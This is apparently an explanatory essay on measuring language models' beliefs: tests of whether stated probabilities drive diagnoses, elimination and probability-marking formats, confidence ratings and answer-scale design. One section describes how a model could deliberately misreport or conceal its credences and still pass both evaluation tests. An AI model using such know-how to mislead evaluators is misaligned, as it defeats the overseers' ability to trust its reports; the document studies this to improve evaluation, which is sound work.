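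The tests assume only that the model follows a noisy choice rule of the general kind described earlier, in which the frequency of each response depends on its expected payoff and on a convex cost. The payoffs may depend on the response and on whether the patient is sick, but must not otherwise vary between patients.

**Independence.** Under these assumptions, a model's credence determines how often it chooses each response. The remaining variation is noise unrelated to whether the patient is sick. So if an observer already knows the credence, learning the model's diagnosis should not help them predict whether the patient is sick, a property statisticians call sufficiency.

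Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 are sick, and not in the other 60, of whom 10 are sick. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are sick. But the disease rate is 50% among the diagnosed patients and 17% among the others, so the model's decisions contain information that the stated 0.3 leaves out. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 had been sick, the rate would have been 30% in both groups and the model would have passed.

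A model doesn't have to be calibrated to pass. If 60 of the 100 patients were sick, the model would still pass as long as the rate was 60% in both groups. Risk aversion can't make a model fail either, because a risk-averse model's choices still depend on the patient only through its credence. But a model that states random numbers and makes random diagnoses also passes, so a second condition is necessary.

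**Cyclic monotonicity.** The diagnoses should also change with the stated probability in a way that some payoffs could explain. Each response has a stake in the disease, which is its payoff if the patient is sick minus its payoff if the patient is healthy. For the first model in the table, the stakes are 15 for diagnosing, 0 for deferring and −25 for ruling out. As its credence rises, the model should move towards responses with higher stakes. If q(r, p) is the frequency of response r at credence p, and d(r) is its stake, then the average stake

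q(1, p)d(1) + q(2, p)d(2) + q(3, p)d(3)

should never fall as p rises.

The evaluator doesn't know the stakes, so Yamin and colleagues used a linear program to find the ones that fit best. They sorted the stated probabilities into five groups of similar size, from lowest to highest, and calculated the response frequencies in each. They scaled the stakes to run from 0 to 1 and found those that maximised the smallest rise in the average between neighbouring groups, ignoring neighbours with identical frequencies. If this smallest rise, the margin, is positive, the average rises at every step where the frequencies change. If it is negative, the average falls somewhere whatever the stakes.

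Here is an example with three groups instead of five.

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average stake if deferring has a stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

With stakes of 0 for ruling out and 1 for diagnosing, the smaller of the two rises is 0.30. Raising the deferral stake to 5/7 makes both rises about 0.39, and no other stakes make the smaller rise larger.

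The condition has a more general form for diseases with several possible stages or causes. Suppose we take any list of credences, with the response frequencies at each one, and move each set of frequencies to the next credence in the list and the last set to the first. This rotation, which the word "cyclic" refers to, should never increase the total expected payoff, because each set of frequencies was the best available at its own credence after subtracting the cost, and rearranging the sets doesn't change the total cost.

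### What the two conditions can establish

Yamin and colleagues prove that this kind of data can test nothing beyond independence and cyclic monotonicity. If a model's responses satisfy both, some agent with suitable payoffs and a suitable cost would hold the stated probabilities as its credences and produce the same joint distribution of stated probabilities, diagnoses and outcomes. If either fails, no such agent exists.

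One direction follows from the arguments above, and the other is proved by constructing the agent. A theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that cyclically monotone frequencies are slopes of some convex function of the expected payoffs. The conjugate of that function is the agent's cost, as it was for the noisy choice rules in the earlier section. With this cost, the agent chooses its responses with the observed frequencies at each stated probability. These frequencies are enough to reproduce the dataset because the real diagnoses carry no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability.

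The monotonicity test is lenient because it allows any payoffs. A model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability rose would pass, because some payoffs would reward that behaviour. A model could also pass by chance. With three responses, the frequencies in each group are a point in a triangle, and choosing the payoffs amounts to choosing a direction along which to order the points. As the direction turns through a full circle, five points in general position appear in 20 of their 120 possible orders. So if the frequencies were unrelated to the stated probabilities, the program would still find a positive margin about one time in six.

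### Four diagnostic tasks

The experiment covered four medical conditions. The patient descriptions for structural heart disease came from a hospital dataset of heart recordings and scans, and those for diabetes or prediabetes came from a US telephone survey. The descriptions for fever in children and colic in crying infants came from probabilistic models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each of the four configurations 200 cases per condition and repeated every question five times.

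A typical case described a male hospital patient aged 50 to 69 with one abnormal measurement on a heart recording. The decision prompt included no payoffs. In it, the researchers asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They used the two replies to classify the response as diagnosing, ruling out or deferring.

All 16 combinations of condition and model failed the independence test. Yamin and colleagues estimated the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the diagnosis adds about the outcome once the stated probability is known. It should be zero, but the estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on crying infants, and every 95% interval lay above zero.

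To measure how much the failures mattered, the researchers also trained a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict the outcome from the stated probability. They then added the diagnosis as an input. The next table shows how much this reduced the squared prediction error on new cases. An asterisk marks a reduction whose 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

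| Condition | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 18.4%* | 9.9%* | 22.4%* | 14.6%* |
| Colic in crying infants | 6.3% | 6.9%* | −3.5% | 11.1%* |
| Fever in children | −0.1% | 1.9%* | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes or prediabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1%* |

If a model stated a probability of 0.3 for a group of patients and diagnosed half of them, an error reduction of 5% would mean that about 40% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others were sick. A reduction of 22% would mean about 52% and 8%. By this standard, most of the failures outside heart disease were small, except for Llama's.

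The prediction results are also more trustworthy than the mutual information estimates. Those estimates come from comparing each data point with its nearest neighbours, and *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) notes that no theory describes how such an estimator behaves in finite samples. That paper therefore compares its estimates with ones from shuffled data, because shuffling removes any extra information. Yamin and colleagues instead used bootstrap intervals, which resample the data without removing that information. Because each case was repeated five times, a chance link between diagnosis and outcome can also appear five times. The random forest comparison guarded against this by keeping all repetitions of a case together in either the training or the test data.

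The models did better on monotonicity. The 95% interval for the margin lay entirely above zero in nine of the 16 combinations. In six it included zero but no negative values, and in one, Llama on fever, it lay just below zero. Thirteen of the 16 estimates were positive, compared with about three expected by chance. Diabetes had the weakest results, with no interval entirely above zero. The largest margin, 0.27, came from Llama on crying infants, where the diagnoses also had the most mutual information with the outcome. A model's diagnoses can therefore follow its stated probabilities closely and still contain information that the probabilities don't.

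Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probability depended on the task. When they told the models that a squared-error rule would score their reports, Llama's answers shifted by 0.22 (root mean square), compared with a standard deviation of 0.10 across repeated answers to the ordinary prompt. The shifts in the other three configurations were no larger than ordinary variation would explain. Another check tested whether answers about related groups were consistent. If a model estimates that 60% of a certain type of patient exercise, and that the risk of diabetes is 10% for those who do and 20% for those who don't, its estimate for the whole group should be 14%. The models' errors on this check were usually much larger than those of a random forest trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. A model can fail this check and still pass the other two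 tests, because a credence can guide decisions without obeying the laws of probability.

### Can the independence test fail without a hidden belief?

The models may have known more than their stated probabilities revealed, but other explanations are possible. Yamin and colleagues ruled out one by recalibrating the stated probabilities to match the outcomes. The estimated mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. That isn't surprising, because recalibration only relabels or merges numbers, which can't supply missing information. Rounding and noise are more plausible causes. The argument that follows is inferred from work on other subjects, and the diagnosis experiment did not test it.

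Models tend to report round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. The three numbers each model used most often made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Llama 4 Scout, which was also in the diagnosis experiment, used only 24 of the 101 available numbers. The disease probabilities that models report may be more varied, but they are probably less fine-grained than whatever guides the diagnosis.

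Rounding can make the diagnosis and the disease dependent even given the model's stated credence. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a credence of 0.26 for half of a group of patients and 0.34 for the rest, writes 0.3 for all of them, and diagnoses the disease whenever its credence is above 0.3. The diagnosis then separates patients with a 34% risk from patients with a 26% risk. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in finance and psychology, where researchers often sort continuous quantities into categories and then find links that would disappear if they controlled for the original quantities.

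But the effect is small. In this example the diagnosis reduces the squared prediction error by less than 1%. Even if the model's credences were spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.45 and it wrote 0.3 for all of them, the reduction would be under 3%. Rounding could explain the results for fever, but not those for heart disease.

Using separate sessions creates a different problem, since a model's credence can vary with the reasoning it samples. Suppose half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk. In each session, the model arrives at the right figure 80% of the time and at the other figure 20% of the time. It honestly reports its credence in one session, and in another it diagnoses the disease if its credence is 0.6. Among the patients for whom it reported 0.2, 40% of those it diagnoses have the disease, compared with 22% of the others. The model fails the test although it concealed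 nothing in either session, because the diagnosis reflects a second noisy estimate, which adds information about the patient's risk.

Social scientists know this problem well. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated summer data in which hot days increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation between the two, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, because the ratings measured temperature imprecisely. Collecting more data makes such false findings more common, since the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample.

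The diagnosis experiment repeated its questions, which lets us estimate how much of the failure noise could explain. If a model's average credence matches the true risk, and single reports vary around that average with a standard deviation of s, replacing a report with the average would reduce the squared prediction error by at most s². On heart disease, s was about 0.08 for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so noise could contribute at most about 0.006. The researchers chose these cases to cover the range of true risks evenly, so even a forecaster who knew every true risk would have an average squared error of about 0.167. Noise could therefore explain a reduction of at most about 4%, compared with the observed 22% and 18%.

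Llama's reports on heart disease were twice as variable, which raises the limit to about 15%, roughly the reduction observed. Noise could also explain most of the smaller failures in the other conditions. These limits assume that a ten-point difference in a model's average credence corresponds to at most a ten-point difference in risk. If a model's credences are too bunched together, noise could explain more.

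Payoffs that vary between patients could cause larger failures. A model might state a 30% probability of disease for both younger and older patients when the true rates are 20% and 40% respectively, but diagnose older patients more readily because it considers the disease more serious at their age. It would then diagnose the disease more often in the group that has more of it, even though it believes both groups face the same risk.

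Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence that better measurement reduces the problem. They repeated the independence test using the latent belief inferred from all sixteen responses instead of a single stated probability. They measured dependence as the average size of the covariance between decision and outcome at a given belief, divided by the overall disease rate. The earlier example, with disease rates of 50% and 17% among patients given the same probability, would score 27%. The most capable models averaged below 5%. But the models and two of the three settings were not part of the diagnosis experiment, and the inferred belief already took into account the decision under test, so that decision could add less information about the outcome.

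An evaluator could check for noise more directly by averaging each patient's five stated probabilities before running the test. If noise caused the failure, averaging should shrink the failure. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (Sajadi, 2026) shows that without outside information about the noise, one can't tell from the data whether a leftover correlation is real. Repeated measurements are one source of that information, but they wouldn't expose rounding, because a model that always rounds 0.26 to 0.3 gives the same answer every time. Asking for the probability and the diagnosis in separate copies of one reasoning text would remove only part of the noise, since the choice of text accounted for about half the variance in stated probabilities in Smolin and Wilder's tests.

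Even if noise explains a failure, the test correctly rejects the claim that the probability the model stated in one session was the credence behind its decision in another. A doctor who wants to predict a model's diagnosis from its stated probability should take the failure seriously, but it isn't evidence that the model was withholding something.

### Misreporting that passes both tests

A model can also pass the test while holding something back. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to a failed attempt to refute the stated probabilities than to proof that the model believes them. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

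Even simple misreporting can go undetected. With only two states, the monotonicity test uses only the order of the stated probabilities, and the independence test depends only on which patients receive the same number. A model that always divided its odds by four before reporting them would therefore pass both tests if its true credences did. It would report 0.2 when its credence was 0.5, just as if the second model in the opening table gave reports that made it look like the first. An evaluator would conclude that the misreporting model put unusually high weight on not missing a disease.

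A model can also conceal what it knows about individual patients if it doesn't act on that knowledge. Suppose its credence that a patient is sick is 0.1 for half the patients and 0.5 for the other half, but it states 0.3 for everyone and always defers. Because its decision never changes, neither test can detect the concealment. The independence test would catch this model only if it used its knowledge, for example by diagnosing more of the patients it believed were at higher risk.

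## Marking several options, or giving each a probability

Educational tests can lose this information too, so from the 1950s onwards researchers tried response formats that give credit for partial knowledge, such as when a test-taker has narrowed a question down to two options. Some evaluators now use these formats on language models.

### Striking out wrong options

In elimination testing, which Coombs, Milholland and Womer studied in 1956, students cross out every option they think is wrong. On a question with K options, they earn one point for each wrong option they strike out and lose K − 1 points for striking out the right one. Striking out an option with credence p has an expected gain of

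(1 − p) − p(K − 1) = 1 − Kp,

so a student should strike out an option only if its credence is below 1/K. Here is a case with four options.

| Option | Credence | Expected gain from striking it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The student should strike out C and D, for an expected score of 1.2. An evaluator can then infer that the student's credence is at most 0.25 in each of C and D and at least 0.25 in each of A and B. The marks don't show that the student thinks A is more likely than B, or how firmly the student rejects C and D. Someone with credences of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24 should strike out the same two options. If the student also names A as the best answer, the evaluator learns that the credence in A is between 0.25 and 0.75. Naming A without striking anything out would show only that it is between 0.25 and 1.

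With three options, three lines through the centre of the triangle, each parallel to a side, divide it into six cells. Massengill and Shuford (1966) drew this diagram, and similar ones for other marking schemes, in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*. A student should strike out two options in the three larger cells, which each cover 2/9 of the triangle's area, and one option in the three smaller cells, which each cover 1/9. If credences are spread evenly over the triangle, the marks carry 2.50 bits and account for 81% of the variance in each credence, compared with 1.58 bits and 69% for a forced choice.

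Students seem to cope well with the format. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared a version of it with ordinary penalties for wrong answers. Elimination reduced guessing and anxiety without raising average grades.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) had 31 language models strike out options they thought were wrong, and used two scoring rules. One was the 1956 rule with every payoff divided by K − 1. The other gave a model the share of the wrong options it had struck out, or zero if it had struck out the right one. The second rule changes what a struck-out option shows about a model's beliefs. If a model considers four options equally likely, its expected score is zero for striking out none, 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 for one, 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33 for two, and 0.25 for three. A model with no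 idea which option is right should therefore strike out two at random, so an evaluator can't conclude that its credence in either was below 0.25.

Llama 3.1 models tended not to eliminate options. Under the second rule, eliminating nothing always scores zero, so uncertainty can't justify it. But the paper describes the prompts as setting the response format and the metrics as setting the score, so the prompts may not have included the scoring rule. If so, the tendency may reflect how the models interpreted the instruction to list wrong answers.

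The paper also checked whether models struck out the option they had given as their single answer. Under either scoring rule, it is never best to strike out an option that is more likely than all the others. Such contradictions were generally more common in smaller models and in those that didn't reason in writing. They show that the two formats did not measure one steady credence, although noise could produce some of them.

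### Ticking every option that could be right

An answerer can tick every option that might be correct, instead of striking options out. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) gives the example of two workers labelling a photograph of an animal. One is sure it shows a cheetah or a leopard, and the other is sure it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can name only one animal, they may say "leopard" and "jaguar". If each can tick two, "cheetah" is the only animal they both tick.

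Ideally, workers would tick exactly the options to which they give a credence above zero. Shah and colleagues prove that no payment can guarantee this, because expected pay changes continuously with credence. The same problem arose with the shortest range that contains half of the probability. If ticking C as well as A and B pays better on average at every positive credence in C, however small, it can't pay worse when that credence is zero.

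To get around this, Shah and colleagues assume that credences are coarse, meaning that each is either zero or greater than a known number ρ, which must be below 1/K. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can distinguish only about seven levels of a quantity. A worker who ticks only the right answer gets the maximum payment, and the payment falls by a fraction ρ for every extra option ticked. A worker who leaves out the right answer gets the minimum payment, which we can take to be zero.

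The next table gives the expected payment, as a share of the maximum, for a worker with credences of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. This worker breaks the assumption whenever ρ is 0.05 or more.

| ρ | Tick A | Tick A and B | Tick A, B and C | Tick all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.500 | 0.768 | 0.876 | **0.885** |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.720 | **0.770** | 0.729 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | **0.640** | 0.608 | 0.512 |

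In general, a worker does better to tick an option if their credence in it is more than a fraction ρ of their total credence in the ticked options, including that one. At ρ = 0.10, ticking only A, B and C implies a credence of at most 0.10 in D and at least 0.09 in each of the others. An evaluator who took the marks literally would wrongly conclude that the worker had ruled D out.

Lowering ρ makes it possible to detect smaller credences, but it also raises the payment to a worker who ticks every option without reading the question. The last column shows this payment, which is 73% of the maximum at ρ = 0.10. Shah and colleagues prove that every other payment rule that works under their assumption pays such a worker more.

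The coarseness assumption is hard to defend for a language model. A softmax gives every answer letter some probability, so if a model's credences resemble its option probabilities, none of them is zero. The round numbers that models mostly state don't support the assumption either, because the underlying credences may be finer. The marks can still show which options have credences above a threshold, if the model responds to the payment.

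### Probability marking

In 1965, Bruno de Finetti published a proposal to have students give every option a probability. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, worked out strictly proper scoring rules for students. In theory, these rules lose no information about a student's credences, because each credence has a different report that maximizes the expected score.

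Scoring a report by the probability it gives to the right option encourages exaggeration, as the absolute loss does. With credences of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, an honest report has an expected score of 0.365, while putting 100% on A has one of 0.50. Suppose the score is a smooth function f of the probability given to the right option. For an honest report to be best, moving a little probability from one option to another must leave the expected score unchanged to first order. So if p is the credence in an option, p × f′(p) must be the same for every option. With three or more options, this can hold for all credences only if p × f′(p) is constant, which makes f a logarithm.

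A logarithmic score falls without limit as the probability given to the right option approaches zero, so one confident mistake could wipe out a student's whole mark. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, therefore used a version that stops falling at very low probabilities. All probabilities below that point receive the same score.

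Massengill and Shuford argued that only probability marking can separate all the situations people call guessing. A student may be unsure of an answer, undecided between two options or undecided between all of them, and schemes with a few fixed responses can't distinguish all these cases. They added that tests without options have the same problem. A student who thinks of two possible answers to a fill-in-the-blank question has to choose one, and the examiner sees only that one. The same is true of a language model that answers in its own words.

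### What happened when students used richer formats

Probability marking is harder to use than a tick box, and students' mistakes could cancel out its advantages. Poizner and colleagues tested this with 507 psychology students by controlling what they knew. The students answered questions on obscure topics such as Kentucky rifles, using fact sheets that ruled out one to four of the five options. A third gave probabilities, a third ranked the options from 5 for the best to 1 for the worst, and a third picked one answer. Those who ranked the options scored the number they had given to the right one.

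Both richer formats were more reliable than right-or-wrong marking, so more of the variation in scores came from differences in knowledge rather than chance. They also did better on an ordinary vocabulary test. Students received four pages of instructions for probability marking. In an earlier trial, 32 students correctly answered an average of 7.6 out of 8 questions about the method.

The results were less clear in a larger comparison, *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997). It applied seven methods to tests in four subject areas, with different students using each method, and judged the results by six criteria. Students used the special features of the new formats surprisingly often, but the best method depended on the subject, and none was consistently better than the others. More able students were on average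 better judges of how much they knew, so they could benefit more from the new formats.

That last finding helps explain why more detailed answers don't always make a better test. A score from probability marking depends on both what students know and how well they judge their own knowledge. Suppose two students each get 70% of a set of yes/no questions right. One always gives the chosen answer a probability of 70%, and the other always gives it 99%. Under the logarithmic score, the first averages −0.61 and the second −1.39. This difference may not help a teacher who wants to know how much history they have learned. An evaluator who wants their credences should look at the probabilities themselves, which may accurately report what each student believes even when the score is poor.

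A low score can also mean that a student is misinformed rather than ignorant. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) analysed six response and scoring methods and showed that misinformed students always have a lower expected score than completely ignorant ones. Under the 1956 elimination rule with four options, a student who strikes out nothing scores zero. A student who is certain of a wrong answer strikes out the other three, including the right one, and scores −1.

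### Language models that distribute probability

A language model can write a probability for every option. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared this method with asking for one answer and one confidence number, and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each. When the model gave a probability for every option, the probabilities had to sum to one. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better) for the probability attached to the final answer on three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical.

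| Model | One confidence number | Two guesses | Every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from the probabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that considering every alternative makes a model less overconfident in its first idea. But much of the gain may come simply from making the probabilities sum to one. When they dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's Brier score rose to 0.236 and Qwen3-4B's to 0.393. When a program then divided each set of probabilities by its total, the scores fell to 0.159 and 0.199, better than when the models made the probabilities sum to one themselves. Suppose a model writes 90% for A and 60% for B. Dividing by the total turns these into 60% and 40%, which may be better calibrated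 but adds no information about what the model believes.

The program's version was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it improved calibration only on the harder tests. So having the models distribute the probability themselves may help. The benefit also depends on the task. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's calibration on a set of olympiad mathematics problems was worse when it gave a full distribution than when it gave a single confidence number.

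Developers have also built models that return a probability for every option without writing any text. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these on a benchmark of about 11,000 questions. The best, SII-Decision-27B, was about as accurate as GPT-6 Sol without reasoning (79.2% against 79.9%) but had a much lower calibration error (0.015 against 0.131). Good calibration on average doesn't show that each distribution is right, however. Another of the models, Jev, had a calibration error of only 0.053 on the benchmark, but in controlled tests it often identified the most likely outcome while greatly overstating its probability.

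A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest probabilities either. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the developer of a model called Laya trained it with a reward built from strictly proper scoring rules, but in tests by Duan and colleagues it had an accuracy of 26% and a calibration error of 0.249.

A written distribution can also differ from the model's own choice. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how people in different countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They compared the percentages each model wrote for the options with the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one with the most probable letter. The written percentages were closer to the survey results, while the letter probabilities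 were too concentrated on one or two options.

Liu and colleagues call the written percentages the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities its behaviour. Here the percentages describe how opinions vary within a country, not how confident the model is that each of several claims is true. A model certain that a country is split 60 to 40 should write 60 and 40. But it would make sense for a model answering as a typical member of the group to pick the option it thinks most members would choose. On more than a third of questions, an evaluator who read only the percentages would predict the wrong answer.

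### Confidence reported after an answer

The most common request is for a single rating of the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. If the model computed that rating only when asked, the rating might have little to do with how the model judged its answer beforehand. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for where the rating originates inside Gemma 3 27B, mostly using trivia questions. They focused on the model's activations at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on a later request for a rating.

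The researchers compared activations on questions where the model later gave high and low ratings. Adding the difference to the activations at the line break raised or lowered the rating. They then copied activations at the line break from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating. This lowered the second rating, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Similar changes one token later had no effect. The effects also appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the point where the model writes its rating, as one would expect if the model forms a judgement first and retrieves it later.

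To test this route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked connections within the network. Blocking access to the question and answer while the model wrote the rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt. It made no difference with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information could take other routes.

The stored judgement contained more than the probability of the answer text. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations from which the model produced the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model automatically makes a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, and that the rating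 mainly reflects this evaluation.

This is good evidence that a reported confidence can draw on something that existed before the request, though it doesn't establish what. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested whether the rating better predicts whether the answer is right or whether the model will stand by it. Eight models first answered questions and rated their confidence. They were then shown their answers, but not their ratings, and had to decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". The first stage didn't mention this decision.

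The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For option probabilities in the four models that answered without reasoning, the difference was only about 0.015. Taking this result at face value would be misleading, because any graded signal that a model compares with a threshold will predict the model's decision better than it predicts the truth.

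The paper therefore removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (0.49). When the paper instead removed the part of the option probabilities that overlapped with the ratings, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

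A probe of Gemma 4 31B's activations straight after its answer, before the request to decide, gave similar results. It predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUC of 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to the ratings, but not to the option probabilities, changed how often the model abstained.

The paper concludes that a confidence rating mainly measures how ready a model is to commit to an answer, rather than how likely it thinks the answer is to be correct. But a mistaken estimate would produce much the same results. Suppose a model wrongly thinks it is an expert on sport. It will give high ratings to its answers about sport and stand by them, although they are no more accurate than its other answers. The extra confidence is still part of what the model believes, even though it predicts the model's decisions and not whether its answers are correct.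 The paper accepts that a subjective estimate doesn't have to be accurate to count as confidence.

Alternatively, the rating may include something other than belief. For example, a model might be cautious about medical questions, so that it rates its answers low and withholds them even when it considers them likely to be right. Removing a cautionary sentence from the decision prompt didn't eliminate the gap, but a model could still be more cautious about some topics than others. An evaluator could test for this by offering the model bets on whether its answer matches the answer key, where a mistake couldn't harm a user. If caution lowers the medical ratings, the model should accept bets at odds it would reject if its ratings matched its beliefs.

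A richer format therefore creates a new report, which can still contain information about a belief or almost none. When Gemma 4 31B rated its answers to one set of exam questions from 0 to 100, it wrote 100 more than 98% of the time. When ratings vary, they help predict what the model will do, as stated probabilities did in the earlier comparison with bets. Option probabilities predicted correctness better than ratings did in models that answered without reasoning. In reasoning models, the ratings did better in four of the seven cases where the paper could compare the two.

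These experiments on activations concern only the answer the model chose, so they aren't evidence that a model also forms a judgement about each rejected option before someone asks for a full distribution. One way to check is the answer-until-correct format, which *Check The Scoreboard* also tried. In this format, a model that answers wrongly is told so and chooses again from the remaining options. If it wrote 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for A, B, C and D, it should choose B after learning that A is wrong, and C after learning that B is wrong too. If it chooses D instead of B, the numbers it wrote for the rejected options don't describe the credences behind its second choice.

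## Designing the answer set to lose less

The answer set and the scoring rule together determine which range of credences leads to each response. Five responses to a yes/no question divide the credences into at most five intervals, but the evaluator can put the four boundaries wherever they are most useful.

### One list, two sets of boundaries

Suppose a question asks how likely an event is and offers 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the boundaries again lie halfway between neighbouring responses, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

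Under the logarithmic score, an answerer with credence p is indifferent between 10% and 30% when

p ln(0.3/0.1) = (1 − p) ln(0.9/0.7).

The left side is the expected gain from saying 30% if the event happens, and the right side is the expected loss if it doesn't. Solving for p gives 0.251/(1.099 + 0.251), or 18.6%. The same calculation puts the next boundary at 39.7%, and by symmetry the other two are at 60.3% and 81.4%.

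| Response | Cell under the Brier score | Cell under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 18.6% |
| 30% | 20 to 40% | 18.6 to 39.7% |
| 50% | 40 to 60% | 39.7 to 60.3% |
| 70% | 60 to 80% | 60.3 to 81.4% |
| 90% | 80 to 100% | 81.4 to 100% |

An answerer with a credence of 0.19 should therefore say 10% under one score and 30% under the other. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove for a broad class of scores that the best report from a finite list is either the nearest permitted value above the true credence or the nearest one below it. The choice of score can change the credence at which the best response switches between two neighbouring values, but only within the range between them.

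The difference is larger if the list also includes 0%. Under the Brier score, 0% is the best response at any credence below 5%. Under the logarithmic score, answering 0% incurs an infinite loss if the event happens, so it is best only when the credence is exactly zero.

### Placing boundaries where credences are common

Suppose credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the evaluator offers k equal intervals. The best estimate for each response is the midpoint of its interval. The error x then ranges evenly from −1/(2k) to 1/(2k), and its mean square is

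k × ∫ from −1/(2k) to 1/(2k) of x² dx = 1/(12k²).

Engineers call this quantisation error, the loss from rounding a continuous quantity to a few levels. The variance before the answer is 1/12, and k equal intervals leave 1/k² of it. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 14 percentage points with two intervals, 5.8 with five and 2.9 with ten. The slightly unequal intervals under the logarithmic score raise the mean squared error by only about 1%, as long as the evaluator knows where they are.

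Equal intervals can lose information unnecessarily when credences are bunched together. Suppose 80% of a model's credences are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and the other 20% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. With boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the model gives the top response four times out of five, and the evaluator can't tell a credence of 0.81 from one of 0.99.

Lloyd's algorithm, which Stuart Lloyd published in 1982, improves the boundaries by repeating two steps. It sets each interval's estimate to the average credence in that interval, then moves each boundary to the midpoint between neighbouring estimates. Neither step can increase the mean squared error. If the boundaries start at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the estimates are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5%, 84.8% and 95%, which moves the upper two boundaries to 73.6% and 89.9%. After more rounds, the boundaries settle near 24%, 48%,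 72% and 90%. The typical error is then 4.1 points, compared with 5.8 for equal intervals.

Making cells narrower where credences are common and wider where they are rare improves many estimates and worsens only a few. But squared error grows with the square of a cell's width, so very wide cells add a lot of error even if they contain few credences. Three of the five responses therefore still cover credences below 72%, even though only 18% of credences fall there.

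The algorithm can also stop too early. If it starts from equal intervals in this example, the boundaries never move, because credences are evenly spread within each cell and each midpoint is already the cell's average. An evaluator should therefore try several starting points. When the possible credences form a finite list, dynamic programming finds the best boundaries directly, as Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia point out in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*.

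Either method requires a rough idea of how the credences are distributed, which could come from stated probabilities on a pilot set of questions. If the pilot is misleading, the boundaries will be less useful, but the meaning of each response will not change.

### Scales that models use badly

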